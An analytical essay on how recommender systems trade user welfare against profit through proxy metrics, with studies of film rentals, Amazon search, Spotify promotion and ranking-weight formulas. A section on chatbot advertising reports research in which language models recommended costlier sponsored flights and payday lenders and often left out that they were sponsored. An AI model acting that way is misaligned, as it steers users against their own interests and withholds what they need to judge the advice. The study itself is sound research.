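Profit can also enter the ranking through a signal that seems neutral. Suppose each film costs the shop $2, so that the prices are $3, $4 and $6. A system that ranks by expected sales value gives A 0.90, B 1.00 and C 0.60. B comes first, as it would if the system ranked by profit, though an engineer could truthfully say that the code never uses margin. A system that ranks by the chance of purchase would put A first, which is the customer's best choice. Both measures are common in online retail, and someone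 who didn't know the shop's costs might think the choice between them was a technicality.

Such signals can also mislead the company. *Profit over Proxies* (2025) describes a hypothetical shop that tests a larger "Buy Now" button and gets 10% more clicks on it. But the larger button may also stop people from browsing for other products, which reduces the average order size and revenue per visitor.

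Providers can also count profit when they test whether to launch a change. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Amazon did this for its product search. *T-REX* (2026) describes a grocery recommender tested live against Amazon-wide systems, and reports gains in "gross contribution profit" as well as clicks and sales.

### How researchers build profit in

Academic work on recommender systems long mostly ignored the provider's interests. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2017) observed that researchers concentrated on finding the most relevant items, which may not be the ones that earn the company most, and used simulations to illustrate what a business might gain by considering both. *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* (2019) found that existing methods still seldom considered the profit from a list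 of recommendations. The field has since grown, and *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023) identified 135 papers on systems that take price, profit and related considerations into account.

Engineers can add profit after the model has made its predictions or while it is still learning. To add it afterwards, a system would multiply the predicted chances for the three films (0.30, 0.25 and 0.10) by their margins and sort again. This leaves the prediction model unchanged but adds work to every request. Engineers can instead change the goal of training so that the model learns to give profitable items higher scores.

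In his doctoral thesis, *Value-Aware Recommendation*, De Biasio adapted four widely used families of algorithm in the second way. The adapted models produced more profitable recommendations than re-ranking did, while keeping them relevant, and responded to requests much faster. He tested them on existing datasets, where "relevant" means consistent with what people had already chosen, so the results give little indication of how much surplus a customer gets.

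A line of code that multiplies by margin is easy to recognise. Once a company trains the margin into a model, the margin's influence is spread across the model's parameters, and a published list of weights like X's could omit it. To detect this influence, an outsider would need the training code and data, or would have to vary the margins and see whether the ranking changed.

### An experiment with film rentals

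Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) studied how much customers lose when a company ranks for profit. For *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, they worked with a telecommunications company that rents films through its customers' televisions. More than 600,000 households took part over half a year.

The company added a menu called "Good Deals" to the film screen. For each household, it drew 15 films from that month's set of 45 popular titles and arranged them in random order. It also randomly assigned households to see either the normal prices or the company's cost for each film, which was 25% lower on average. Because both price and position were randomized, the researchers could separate their effects from the appeal of particular films.

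They wanted to know whether position changes how people react to price. Economists measure this reaction by *price elasticity*, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Among households with the premium package, elasticity was about −0.30 in most of the menu but −0.23 in the two leftmost slots, where people look first. A 10% price rise would reduce these households' purchases by roughly 3% in an ordinary slot and 2.3% in a prominent one. For households with the standard package, the reductions would be about 7.6% and 6.9%.

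In the mathematical model that accompanies the experiment, this difference puts the company's interests in conflict with its customers'. Each side has an ideal film for the prominent slot, and the company's ideal costs more because customers accept higher prices for a film in that slot. The two sides agree on the order if the films all cost less than the customers' ideal or all cost more than the company's. If the costs fall between the two ideals, the company promotes the costlier film even though customers would gain more from seeing the cheaper one there.

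Zhang and colleagues then simulated the best order for 1,000 random sets of 15 films. When the company ordered a set for profit, customers got 8.44% less surplus on average than under the order that was best for them. In the worst set they lost 28.7%. Ordering for the customers' benefit would have reduced the company's profit by 7.17%. Under the profit order, total welfare (surplus plus profit) was only 2.07% below its maximum, since much of what customers lost went to the company.

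More surprisingly, the profit order gave customers at least as much surplus as several common methods. Zhang and colleagues simulated a menu that favours a customer's preferred genre, as well as lists of the most sold, most rated and highest-rated films. Someone who had been using a best-seller list would probably not notice if the company switched to maximising profit. But these methods are simple, and matching or beating them is a modest achievement for a system that already uses information about how demand responds to price and position.

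I would be wary of carrying the 8.44% to other services.

There were only 2,238 sales from the menu, and households saw just two price levels, while surplus depends on whether people would still have bought at much higher prices. The simulation reordered 15 films rather than choosing from the 2,000 or more in the catalogue, which would give a company far more room to favour itself. On the other hand, the effect of position on price sensitivity appeared mainly in the first four months, which suggests that households learned to trust the prominent slots less. The effect also held only for popular, well-rated or recent films. And if the measured elasticities are right, the company could have earned more by raising its prices without changing the order.

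### Own brands and paid positions

A provider that sells its own products alongside those of other merchants may rank its own higher, a practice called *self-preferencing*. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) gave a panel of shoppers a browser extension that recorded their Amazon search results. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that were similar in the features the researchers could observe. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the advantage sponsored products received.

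Amazon may know things that a browser extension can't record, such as how often customers return a product, so the gap does not prove bias. Amazon told a US congressional committee in 2019 that it applies the same criteria to its own offers and those of other sellers. In December 2022 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Amazon to treat sellers equally when choosing the featured offer on a product page. The Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

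In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Their complaint alleges that Amazon favoured its own products over ones it knew to be better and crowded out relevant search results with advertisements. Amazon's staff allegedly classed some of these advertisements as "defects" because they had little to do with the search. According to the complaint, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told managers to accept more of them because the advertising income exceeded the sales Amazon lost.

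If that is true, Amazon did roughly what the video shop does when it accepts 15 cents to show film C. Amazon said the suit was wrong on the facts and the law. In 2024 the judge let the federal claims proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027, so the allegations about search advertising remain unproven.

Spotify sells promotion for a royalty discount instead of an upfront fee. Under Discovery Mode, which it began testing in 2020, an artist or label picks songs to promote, and Spotify makes its system more likely to recommend them in places such as Radio and Autoplay. In return, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from those plays, so they cost it less than plays of an otherwise identical song outside the programme.

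In November 2025 a subscriber sued Spotify in federal court in New York, calling Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. Spotify called the claims nonsense and said they misrepresented how the programme works. The court had not ruled on the merits by the end of that year. Whether listeners are worse off depends on how much less suitable a song can be than the one it displaces, which can't be determined from the royalty terms.

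### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbots now recommend products too, and some of their providers have begun selling ads. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads.

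OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says the company shows advertisements on its Free and Go plans to help pay for infrastructure. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. When the US test began, The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reported that the advertisements do not appear to users under 18 or beside sensitive topics such as health and politics, and that earlier chats help determine which advertisement a user sees. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* instead says that OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the current question, rough location and device, and will personalise them only after asking the user.

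OpenAI promises that advertisements are always labeled and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, they are paid positions next to the answer and add no profit term to it. Commission is harder to keep separate from the ranking. When OpenAI introduced purchases in ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee per sale and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But it also said that, when ranking merchants who sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether they had enabled its checkout. A merchant who paid the fee could therefore rank higher because of a signal that OpenAI had included for the user's convenience.

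In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models behave when a company puts its commercial wishes into their instructions. The models acted as assistants for a flight-booking site. Their instructions named some airlines as sponsors and encouraged the models to favour them, without requiring it. In the main test, each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much.

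Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest often made it recommend the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more when told this.

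These models did not behave like the profit-maximising video shop. Maier and colleagues repeated part of the study and, for GPT-3.5, varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the results by a few percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to around 90%. GPT-3.5 responded to the word "sponsor" and to what the customer could afford, but hardly to how much the company would earn.

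Wu and colleagues also had customers ask to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time.

Both teams used another language model to judge the answers, and the exact rates depend heavily on which judge is used. When Maier and colleagues gave the same answers from ten openly available models to three different judges, the share classified as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%. The judges classified between 5% and 34% of all answers as not disclosing the sponsorship. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, less often than in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. The results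 show that a mild commercial instruction sways many models, but they don't reliably establish how often a particular model favors the sponsor over its users.

In the most worrying test, people in financial distress sought help and the sponsors were payday lenders. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 trials, but they counted any answer containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", which would include warnings against these loans. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even finding no errors in 30 answers is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

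Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could avoid sponsored recommendations by adding a sentence to their message. The sentence asked for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. The table may have contributed little to this drop. The sponsored flight was always the more expensive, so an instruction to pick the cheapest rules it out, and that instruction without a table reduced the rate to 2% for the open models and 7% for OpenAI's. The experiment also gave the model both flights. If a booking site never passes the cheaper flight to its chatbot, the customer can't find it by asking for a table.

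## What makes a signal a good proxy

Suppose a video service wants to rank videos purely by what each user would value on reflection. It can predict clicks accurately, but clicks are only loosely related to what users would value. Its predictions of survey answers are closer to that goal but rough, because it has few answers to learn from. The service has to decide how much weight to give each prediction.

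In *Choosing the Right Weights*, the paper that quotes TikTok's formula, Milli and colleagues study this decision with a model of one user and two suppliers, who offer one item each. The system ranks the items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours. The user does well if the item she values more comes first. Behaviours differ in three ways that matter:

- *Value-faithfulness* is how much likelier a behaviour is on the item the user values more. If she would like the better video 12% of the time and the worse one 2% of the time, a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.10.
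- *Noise* is the error in predicting the behaviour. It is measured as a variance, which reflects how far the prediction would move if the model had learned from a different sample of data. Rare behaviours tend to have noisy predictions because the model has seen few examples.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how much it costs a supplier to increase a behaviour without improving the item. Clicks score badly on this, since a misleading title costs almost nothing.

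### The best weights for the user

Leave gaming aside for now. Write *F* for a behaviour's faithfulness, σ² for its variance and *w* for its weight. On average the better item outscores the worse one by the sum of *wF* over all behaviours, but prediction errors blur this lead. The better item comes first with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j F_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

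where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio of signal to noise into a probability. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and a ratio of 1 gives 84%.

A little more weight on behaviour *j* strengthens the signal in proportion to *F*ⱼ and adds noise in proportion to *w*ⱼσⱼ². At the best weights, moving weight from one behaviour to another can't help, so the ratio of these two effects must be the same for every behaviour. It follows that

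$$w_j^* \propto \frac{F_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

The best weight on a behaviour is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its variance.

Suppose a click has a faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, while a predicted survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 10 and 3.33, so the click should get 75% of the weight and the survey answer 25%, even though the survey answer is three times as faithful. The table shows how often the better item would come first under these and other weights.

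| Weight on click / survey | Survey variance 0.09 | Survey variance 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 75% / 25% | **84.1%** | 89.0% |
| 50% / 50% | 81.4% | **92.1%** |
| 25% / 75% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| 0% / 100% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

An engineer who weighted the two signals only by faithfulness would choose the 25/75 row. With the noisier survey predictions, that weighting does barely better than ignoring one of the signals.

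In the right-hand column, the company has collected enough survey answers to cut the variance to 0.03. Both ratios are then 10, so the weights should be equal. This takes about three times as many answers if the error shrinks as it does for a simple average. The company's survey budget therefore affects whether revealed or stated preference has more influence on the ranking.

The formula assumes that errors in different predictions are independent. Errors in predicting clicks and viewing time are probably correlated, in which case using both signals helps less than the formula implies. The company also needs to know how faithful each signal is, which requires some trustworthy evidence of what users value.

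### How well companies predict survey answers

Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows users the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of these questions. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. The company could ask more often, but each question interrupts the user.

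Models trained on such data make weak predictions. At a workshop organised by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform said that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for roughly 4% of the variation. A weak prediction can still improve a ranking on average, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular person will like a particular post. Several platforms also found that how well the same model worked varied by subject, such as cats or politics, or by user.

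TikTok adds predicted survey answers to its ranking score, each with its own weight. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured how well its model identified videos that people said they didn't like. When the model compared a disliked video with another from the survey, it gave the disliked one the higher predicted chance of dislike 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Some TikTok users are much more willing to answer surveys than others, so a model trained on the answers mostly learns the tastes of people who answer readily. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict who would respond, then gave more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. This raised the figure from 74% to 77%. In the quarter of cases where a response was least likely, it rose from 71% to 86%, although these cases also have the fewest answers to check against. The researchers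 acknowledge that some people may answer at random, which reweighting can't correct.

The wording of the question affects faithfulness too. Participants in the workshop said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. If nearly every post gets the same answer, the answers show little difference between better and worse posts. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

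Kuaishou's researchers checked their survey question by comparing the answers with users' behaviour. People engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying, which is evidence that they weren't tapping answers at random. But a survey adds the most information when it disagrees with behaviour, so a company that kept only the questions whose answers closely matched behaviour would be keeping the least informative ones.

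### When suppliers respond to the weights

Suppliers who know which behaviours count can try to produce them. In Milli and colleagues' model, each supplier chooses how much effort to put into raising each behaviour, and the cost grows with the square of the effort. The most profitable effort on a behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by the cost of manipulating it, so suppliers work hardest on behaviours that have a high weight and are easy to manipulate.

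Both suppliers face the same costs and compete for the same top position, so they make the same effort. If both write misleading titles, the effects cancel out, and each item is as likely to come first as it would be with honest titles. The best weights for the user therefore don't change, and how easily suppliers can game a signal makes no difference to her.

Suppliers do lose out, because they spend effort on manipulation that gains them nothing. The best weights for them are the ones that discourage manipulation most, which put more weight on behaviours that are hard to fake. Suppliers waste more effort when the system is moderately noisy than when it is very accurate or very inaccurate. A little manipulation seldom changes the order in a very accurate system, and the order in a very inaccurate one is mostly luck, so they have little reason to manipulate either.

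Milli and colleagues point out that the result for users would not hold if effort made items better, because the weights would then affect the quality of the items available to recommend. The result also requires that all suppliers need the same effort to raise engagement. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted high engagement. Someone who copies proven posts can produce engagement with less effort than someone who writes new ones, so the two suppliers' efforts don't cancel out, and the copier moves up the ranking.

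Suppliers can also change what they make. Leaked Facebook documents reported that political parties in the European Union felt a ranking change had forced them to be more negative, which led them towards more extreme policies. The model can't represent this, because it treats the value of each item as fixed. An ordinary experiment wouldn't detect it either, because if a company tries new weights on 1% of users, a political party still writes for the other 99%.

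Surveys of randomly chosen users are harder to game than likes or reports, since a supplier can't arrange for its supporters to be asked. Groups of users organise to report or block posts they oppose, so some companies limit the effect of these signals. But a ranking system mostly uses predicted survey answers rather than actual ones, so a supplier could still learn to imitate the features the model associates with satisfaction.

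### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried the user's formula, without any supplier response, on data about roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The dataset gives the number of people in each demographic group who chose each of six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

The researchers had no survey of what readers valued, so they treated a "love" as one unit of value and measured the faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with love. They took links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, calculated weights from one month's data and used those weights to rank the next month's links. They compared the formula with weights based on faithfulness alone and with Facebook's own weights, which counted each emoji reaction five times as much as a like.

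The formula's ranking produced the most user value. Its top links also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality sites. Weights based on faithfulness alone were highest for loves and likes, while the formula gave the most weight to loves and wows.

The result for user value is partly circular, because the researchers used correlations with love both to set the weights and to score the outcome. The results for misinformation and site quality are better evidence, since neither was part of their definition of value.

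The test also measures faithfulness differently from the model. In the model, faithfulness is a gap between two probabilities, and a common behaviour can have a larger gap as well as a larger variance. The test uses a correlation, which doesn't have that scale, so dividing it by the variance tends to penalise common reactions such as the like. Some of the improvement may have come from favouring rarer reactions. The ranking was the same for everyone and no reader saw it, so the test can't show how people would have responded to it.

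### The same formula with revenue as the target

The formula would work equally well for a provider that cared only about its income. The paper considers only users and suppliers, so this example extends it. In place of faithfulness, it uses a revenue gap, which is how much more likely a behaviour is on the item that earns the provider more. Suppose the gap is 0.1 for a click and 0.05 for a satisfied survey answer, and the variances are still 0.01 and 0.09. The ratios of gap to variance are 10 and 0.56, so the click now gets about 95% of the weight.

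| | Weights best for the user (75/25) | Weights best for revenue (95/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Item the user values more comes first | 84% | 79% |
| Item that earns more comes first | 72% | 76% |

Both sets of weights apply to the same two signals, so an outsider who saw only the 95% and 5% weights couldn't tell why the survey counts for so little. A company that ranked entirely for its users would choose the same weights if its survey predictions were very noisy, with a variance of 0.54.

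The company that ranks for users would have more reason to pay to reduce that noise than the company that ranks for revenue. Cutting the survey variance from 0.09 to 0.03 raises the first company's success rate from 84% to 92%, but the second's only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The second company therefore has little reason to buy the extra answers, and its predictions stay poor. Its engineers could then truthfully say that stated preferences are too noisy to deserve more weight.

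### Standing in for outcomes months away

Companies fit proxies to their own goals, most openly when they choose launch metrics. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that platforms prioritize long-term business outcomes, which they usually monitor every quarter or year. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of them too short to measure such outcomes. A typical problem is to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months later.

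A formula that makes this kind of prediction is called a *surrogate index*. The simplest, an *autosurrogate*, uses the short-run change in the same measure, for example predicting a rise in daily users in the sixth month from a rise in the first week. Participants said that it is often hard to find a more elaborate formula that predicts better.

Netflix's data partly supports using short-term forecasts in place of long-term measurements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared forecasts from 14 days of data with the effects measured on day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the forecasts identified as few as 65% of the changes that the long-run data would have justified launching. Both figures can be true if most changes have no clear effect, since the two methods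 will usually agree on those.

A company that wants a more elaborate index can look for short-run behaviours that predict which users stay. As with ranking weights, differences between users can distort the result, because people with more free time both click more today and are more likely to stay. Researchers varied the number of advertisements in a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, and found that estimates of the effects from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

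Past experiments are a better source, but they can also mislead. If a test group happens to include unusually keen users, both its clicks and its later retention will be high. Sigerson and colleagues note that clicks and retention appear strongly linked even in fake experiments, where nobody received any change. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare clicks in one half with retention in the other, because a lucky draw in one half doesn't affect the other.

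*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), by researchers at Google, presents a method for building a composite proxy. The long-term measure a company cares about is often noisy and slow to respond, so the method uses past experiments to find a weighted combination of faster measures to use as the main outcome of future tests.

Netflix's method deals with cases where an experiment can measure the main business outcome, called the *north star*, but only imprecisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines it with a more sensitive proxy, using weights approximately proportional to

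$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

Γ describes how closely the true effects on each measure go together with effects on the north star, and it plays the same role as faithfulness in the user's formula. The bracketed expression is a more complicated version of the variance. Σ describes how much true effects vary between experiments, and Ω describes how much individual users vary. The number of users in each group is *n*, and *z* describes how strict the test for launching is. As *n* grows, the noise term shrinks and all the weight moves to the north star.

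Chou applied this to 15 Netflix experiments in which the north star was plays and the proxy was clicks. The spread of effects was about twelve times the typical measurement error for clicks, but only twice for plays. With 5 million users in each group, the best blend to decide by was 52% clicks and 48% plays. At 25 million it was about 90% plays, and below about 2 million it was clicks alone, even though Netflix values plays more.

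According to the workshop, short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way, but reversals are more common when a company changes how it ranks for quality or relevance. For example, Bing once deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, which a naive measure would count as engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

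A company's own staff can also game a surrogate. If past experiments show that users who return on day 7 tend to stay for months, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, but the figure then no longer predicts who will stay. Short experiments contain too many heavy users and may miss people who don't open the app during the test, so the proxies may fit occasional visitors badly.

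All these techniques could in principle predict whether users will be glad of a change six months later, but companies fit them to retention, plays or revenue, which they already record, whether or not those measures track users' welfare. Companies often judge surveys by the same kind of measure. Yu and colleagues report that the share of TikTok users who say they like a video correlates strongly with daily active users, and they cite a 0.01% rise in long-term retention as evidence for one improvement to their survey model. A survey question that captured users' reflective preferences but didn't predict whether they return would be harder to justify by that standard.

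## How companies select the proxies they use

A company's ranking formula can favour profit even if profit is not one of its inputs. Engineers propose new signals and weights, and the company keeps those that do well in tests on its chosen measures. If income is one of these measures, the formula will accumulate signals that raise income, including some that engineers proposed for other reasons.

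### How profit entered Amazon's search tests

The most detailed public account of this process is The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019), which covers Amazon's product search. Its sources were unnamed people who had worked on the project or knew about the internal discussions.

Amazon's search team, A9, ran a system that weighed more than 100 variables for each listing when a customer searched for a product. These included shipping speed, customer ratings and recent sales, but had never included profit. The system gave priority to relevance and units sold because these tended to predict customer satisfaction.

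For several years the managers of Amazon's own brands had asked A9 to rank their products higher, pointing out that supermarkets and drugstores promote their own brands beside the national ones. A9's managers replied that this would conflict with Amazon's principle of starting with the customer, and one former search executive said the team "fought tooth and nail". But A9 had become less independent. It had once reported to its own chief executive, but by 2019 it reported to Doug Herrington, the head of retail, and his boss, Jeff Wilke. Herrington's team had lobbied for the change.

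The retail executives first proposed a new ranking variable, *contribution profit*, the money left from a sale after costs such as shipping and advertising. Amazon's lawyers rejected it. In 2017 European regulators had fined Google €2.42 billion for using its search engine to favour its own comparison-shopping service, and the lawyers thought an explicit profit variable could cause similar trouble.

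The executives then turned to the tests that A9 used to judge new variables. In a system called Weblab, engineers tried each proposed variable on some of Amazon's shoppers for a few weeks and compared the results with a control group. A dashboard showed the effect on units sold, the dollar value of orders and a few other measures. Amazon added contribution profit to the dashboard, which took a lot of work because engineers had to extract shipping data from the warehouses to calculate it for every item on sale.

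A review committee had to approve every addition to the algorithm. According to one person involved, the committee sent engineers back to work when a variable lowered the profit score, and A9 later added variables that raised it. The person would not name these variables. A new variable also had to improve Amazon's other measures, such as units sold, so the committee would not approve one merely because it promoted expensive goods that fewer people bought.

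Suppose an engineer proposes ranking products higher if they fit in small boxes. Small boxes are cheaper to ship, so contribution profit rises, and if they also arrive sooner, more customers may buy. If the committee approves the variable, an outsider reading the code would see that it favours small boxes but find no mention of profit. People who worked on the real project called such variables "proxies" for profit, and acknowledged that some could also benefit customers.

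Amazon denied the report. Its spokeswoman said the company had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. She said it had considered long-term profitability for many years when testing new features, as any shop would, but did not make decisions on that measure alone. She gave the example that Amazon had made items with same-day delivery easier to find even though this reduced profit. Search Engine Land's *Report alleges Amazon manipulating search results to boost its products, profit* quotes a longer statement in which Amazon said profitability was "not in any way a key driver" of what it showed customers.

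Much of this denial is compatible with what the newspaper's sources described. They agreed that the formula contained no profit variable, and said that Amazon had changed its launch metrics instead. The two accounts differ on how much the profit score counted in the committee's decisions. If Amazon's example is accurate, a lower score did not always block a change. The claim that it sometimes blocked one comes from a single unnamed person. Amazon declined to discuss its internal deliberations or explain why A9's engineers considered the new emphasis significant. The people on the project did not know how much the change had helped Amazon's own brands, which made up about 1% of its retail sales.

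### What a profit test does to users

Whether users gain or lose from a profit test depends on how often changes that raise profit also help users. Let *U* be the effect of a proposed change on users and *P* its effect on profit, each measured in standard deviations across all of the engineers' proposals. Assume that *U* and *P* are jointly normal with correlation *r* and means of zero, so half of all proposals help users and half harm them.

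For a change with a given profit effect, the expected user effect is *rP*. If the company releases only changes that raise profit, the average *P* among them is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The average effect on users is therefore

$$E[U \mid P>0] = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,r$$

The average released change improves things for users by 0.40 standard deviations at *r* = 0.5 and makes them worse by 0.16 at *r* = −0.2. The company uses the same rule in both cases, so it can harm users without anyone there intending to.

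Now suppose the company also tests for user benefit and releases a change only if *U* and *P* are both positive. The average becomes

$$E[U \mid U>0,\,P>0] = \frac{(1+r)/(2\sqrt{2\pi})}{1/4+\arcsin(r)/(2\pi)}$$

The denominator is the share of proposals that pass both tests.

| Correlation *r* | Average user effect, profit test only | Released changes that harm users, profit test only | Average user effect, both tests | Proposals that pass both tests |
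|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.40 | 33% | +0.90 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | +0.80 | 25% |
| −0.2 | −0.16 | 56% | +0.73 | 22% |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | 67% | +0.60 | 17% |

If the company uses only the profit test, a third of the changes it releases harm users even when the correlation is 0.5. Adding the test for user benefit prevents all of these harmful releases, but users still miss out on improvements that would cost the company money. At *r* = −0.2, 50 of every 100 proposals would help users, but the company releases only 22 of them.

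A company cannot observe *U* and has to use a stand-in, as Amazon did with units sold. Let ρ be the correlation between the stand-in and the true effect on users. If the company releases changes that improve both profit and the stand-in, the average effect on users has the same sign as *r* + ρ. At *r* = −0.2, the average effect is positive only if ρ is above 0.2, however closely the stand-in is related to profit. Units sold may well be correlated that strongly with users' benefit, since people mostly buy things they want, but people also tend to buy what the shop puts in front of them.

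An average harm of 0.16 standard deviations would be hard to notice in any single release because the effects of individual changes vary so much. But if the effects of 100 changes simply add up, the expected total is −16 standard deviations, give or take about 10, and users have roughly a 95% chance of ending up worse off.

The calculation treats engineers' proposals as random. One of the newspaper's sources thought that Amazon's engineers would respond to the committee by designing features to raise profit. If they did, the average *P* of released changes would rise. The expected effect on users is *rP*, so the benefit or harm to users would also rise.

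Outsiders don't know *r* for any of these companies, and it may change over time. In the two-selves model, for example, *r* can be positive in early tests and turn negative as content becomes more tempting.

### Why short tests favour quick signals

Launch tests usually last only a week or two. People click within seconds but may take months to give up on a service that disappoints them. In a hypothetical example, 2% of users leave a service each month. A change that removes misleading titles reduces this to 1.9% but immediately reduces clicks per user by 1%.

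| Time since the change | Users remaining, compared with control group | Clicks per user | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +0.05% | −1% | −0.95% |
| 6 months | +0.6% | −1% | −0.4% |
| 12 months | +1.2% | −1% | +0.2% |
| 24 months | +2.5% | −1% | +1.5% |

Total clicks match the control group's after about ten months, and later gains make up for the earlier losses within two years, so the change eventually benefits even a company that cares only about clicks. A two-week test with 100,000 users per group would show the loss of clicks, but random variation would usually hide the gain in users. A company relying on this test would approve a change that added misleading titles.

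Facebook had a similar timing problem when it tested a partly chronological feed in 2018. Time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended, so the company measured only part of the effect.

User satisfaction is harder to measure than clicks, even when it changes immediately. Suppose 5 million people see a new ranking and 5 million see the old one. The company records everyone's clicks, so it can reliably detect an effect on clicks of about 0.002 standard deviations. If only 1% of users answer a satisfaction survey, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is ten times as large, about 0.02. Most ranking changes have effects too small for such surveys to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. An internal Facebook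 document from 2020 described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

This weakens any rule meant to protect users. A company might refuse to release a change if the survey shows a statistically significant fall in satisfaction. With 50,000 answers from each group, a change that lowered satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations would fail this test only about one time in three. The company could truthfully report that it checks every change for harm, even though most changes of this size would pass.

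As with ranking weights, noise can give a company that cares only about satisfaction a good reason to decide by clicks. Suppose the effect on satisfaction, as measured by a survey, has a correlation of 0.2 with the true effect. Releasing changes that score above zero on the survey then raises satisfaction by 0.80 × 0.2, or 0.16 standard deviations per release. Suppose also that the measured effect on clicks has a correlation of 0.9 with the true effect on clicks, which has a correlation of 0.3 with the true effect on satisfaction. If the errors are independent, releasing changes that score above zero on clicks raises satisfaction by 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.22 standard deviations per release. Clicks are the better guide here, but only while the 0.3 correlation holds, and the company needs good long-run surveys to know whether it does.

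Companies also select survey questions. Several told the workshop organised by Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Several companies had at least one model of survey answers that correlated with long-term retention, though others did not.

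### YouTube's switch to watch time

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. A company that released changes only if they increased clicks would have rejected this one.

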